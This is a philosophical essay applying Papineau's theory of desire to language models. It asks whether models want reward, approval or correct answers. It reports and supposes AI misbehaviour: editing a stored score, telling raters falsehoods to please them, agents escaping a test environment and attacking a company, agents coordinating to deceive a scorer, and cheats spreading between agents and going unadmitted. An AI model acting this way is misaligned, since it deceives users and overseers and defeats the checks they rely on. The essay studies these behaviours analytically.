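Papineau denies that every desire is really for passing on genes, even though all selection in evolution depends on it. People aim at warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, which on the whole helped their ancestors to reproduce. They eat chocolate even when they know it does nothing for their reproductive success, whereas imaginary "super-rational" beings would choose every action by calculating which would pass on the most genes.

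To apply the theory to a language model, researchers first have to find something in it that works like a desire. Desires work together with beliefs, so this component should push the model towards one outcome while other parts supply information about how to reach it. Suppose the question-answering model, now working as an agent with access to its own files, contains such a component. Which outcome the component is a desire for depends on which outcome it produced that caused training to keep it.

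| Possible desire | What the component should bring about by any available means | Behaviour that would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | Text that the model predicts well | Writing dull, repetitive text whenever it can choose what to write |
| Reward | A high recorded score | Changing the score in the file where the training program stores it |
| Approval | A satisfied rater | Telling a rater who believes in Sydney that Sydney is the capital |
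| Good answers | Correct and useful answers | Correcting that rater and losing points |

A desire for low loss, which would be the counterpart of a desire to pass on genes, is the least plausible of these purposes. During pretraining, the model had no influence over the text it had to predict, so no component could have persisted by making that text more predictable.

The other three could all arise in reinforcement learning. We can choose between them using Papineau's later proposal that a desire is for the earliest result it should produce regardless of what the agent believes. If the component steers the model to the correct answer by whatever means its information suggests, the desire is for correct answers, and the approval and reward that follow are later effects. If it leads the model to say "Canberra" to one rater and "Sydney" to another, approval is the earliest result that stays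 the same. If it also leads the model to alter the file when that is easier than pleasing anyone, the result that stays the same is a high score.

The comparison with genes gives only limited reassurance that a model won't aim at reward. Papineau suggests that evolution gave people short-term aims because working out how to maximise descendants would have overtaxed their brains. A capable model may be able to work out how to maximise reward. Its training data covers reinforcement learning extensively, and working out what a grader rewards can be easier than solving the task. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which late copies of o3 sided with the grader, show that training can at least increase a disposition to do this.

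Papineau's account of belief also applies to the model's overconfidence. He considers people whom evolution has disposed to believe, against the evidence, that they won't be hurt in a fight, so that they don't flinch. This belief has a special purpose that it can serve even if it is false. Its normal purpose is still to help satisfy desires, which requires it to be true, so Papineau holds that the normal purpose determines the belief's content. Similarly, training on raters' scores might strengthen an internal signal of certainty because it makes answers sound sure. If the model also uses that signal to decide when to look something up, the signal can serve its purpose of making answers sound sure while failing to guide that decision correctly.

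### Objections to the theory of desire

Some desires seem to have the wrong selection history, or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, which is too new to have been selected for, a wish for sunny weather, which can't help bring it about, and the desire for suicide, which never helped anyone's ancestors. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to basic desires and the concepts they contain, and that people can combine those concepts in new ways. According to the encyclopedia, he would have to work this out in detail.

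The problem is greater for a language model, because users constantly ask for new things. A user might want a limerick about a dentist in Poznań, which no training episode rewarded the model for producing. Someone could reasonably say that training selected a general tendency to do what the prompt asks, and that the prompt supplies the details. But the lasting desire would then be something like "do as the prompt asks", which isn't in the table.

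On a rival theory, a desire is for whatever result reinforces the behaviour it causes. This would make reward the object of a model's desires almost by definition. Papineau objects that people can satisfy a desire without reinforcing the means. After many trips to the corner shop for chocolate, he has no wish to visit the shop for its own sake. A model with frozen weights is a more extreme case, because nothing it achieves after training reinforces anything. If such a model has desires, a defender of the reinforcement theory must either identify their objects from its training or accept that they have none.

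Perhaps the most serious objection is that a model may have no desires for the theory to apply to. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau says that the analysis depends on features of belief-desire psychology that many simple biological systems lack. A model whose habits each connect one kind of prompt to one kind of answer would also lack them. It could have the function of giving good answers, and even a goal in Butlin's sense, without wanting anything.

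### Looking at what the model now does

A different approach starts from present behaviour. In the 2026 *Philosophy of AI* version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Selection is only one of five conditions on representation that they consider. The others are that internal states carry information about the world, affect what the model does, take part in recognisable reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. They argue that language models meet all five.

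But representing the world isn't enough for wanting anything. Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory of desire also requires robust dispositions to act. They examine two traditions. Interpretationists hold, roughly, that a system has desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour, and representationalists hold that it has them if internal representations play the right part in producing its behaviour. On both views, they think, the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Behaviour in games suggests that some outputs may be, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't find the evidence decisive.

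They also direct questions about representation primarily at the language model, and questions about action at the chatbot that engineers build on it. This makes sense, because the model outputs a list of probabilities, which isn't an action until some software picks a token or runs a command.

The two approaches disagree about the network that copies DQN. Butlin holds that it has no goals, because of how it learned. If goals depend on stable dispositions instead, the network has whatever goals DQN has, since it would make the same moves. The test of dispositions is clearly better for predicting what a model will do, but Butlin's account is more useful for saying what would count as a failure by the standard that the model's own training established.

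Long, flexible sequences of action are the best evidence of stable aims. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. So much coordinated effort is hard to explain without mentioning the score.

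Other evidence suggests that an apparent aim can depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. The agents' weights and the history that gave those weights their functions were the same in both cases.

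The labels on the cheats help distinguish a desire for acceptance from imitation. An agent that wanted its work accepted would have good reason to avoid a cheat that a reviewer had already rejected. Yet most agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, while nearly all copied cheats labelled as accepted. This difference suggests that acceptance may have mattered to some agents, but most of the copying needs another explanation. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

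### Inferences that fail

The fact that engineers trained a model to lower the loss doesn't imply that the model wants low loss. Inferring that it does confuses what the training process does with what the trained model does. Training kept the parts that lowered the loss, much as evolution kept the organs that helped animals reproduce, without giving those organs a desire for descendants. For a model to want low loss, something inside it would have to use the loss to guide what it does. A particular model might contain such a thing, but showing this would take evidence from inside the model or from its choices. The fact that gradient descent lowered the loss isn't enough, because it is true of every trained model.

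Similarly, the fact that designers built a model to help does not show that the model aims to help. People build umbrellas to keep themselves dry, but umbrellas have no aims. The designers' intention can make an unhelpful answer a failure, but it affects what the model pursues only through the data, rewards and tests they choose. Putting the same weights to a new use would change the model's deployment function but not its dispositions.

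A model trained on raters' scores doesn't necessarily want approval, because habits such as sounding sure and being polite could have earned the same scores.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they say that a model can't have goals because it only predicts the next token. Tokens are just the form its outputs take. DQN produced only joystick moves, but on Butlin's account it had goals because of how it learned to choose those moves. The sceptics' argument works for a model that has only been pretrained, since all of its training was in prediction. If the model has also had reinforcement learning, the argument ignores the part of its training that matters to whether it has goals.

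An agent that stores the outputs for three tests misleads whoever relies on those tests, but it may not have meant to. 茄子 reports that, according to the UK institute, cheating doesn't show a human-like intent to deceive. Asking the model won't settle whether it meant to deceive, since the institute also found that models don't always admit to having cheated. The motive matters when engineers choose a remedy. If an agent cheats because it wants its work accepted, consistent rejection should discourage it. If it is copying what it has seen, Vaid's results suggest that rejection will do little as long as other agents can read the cheat.
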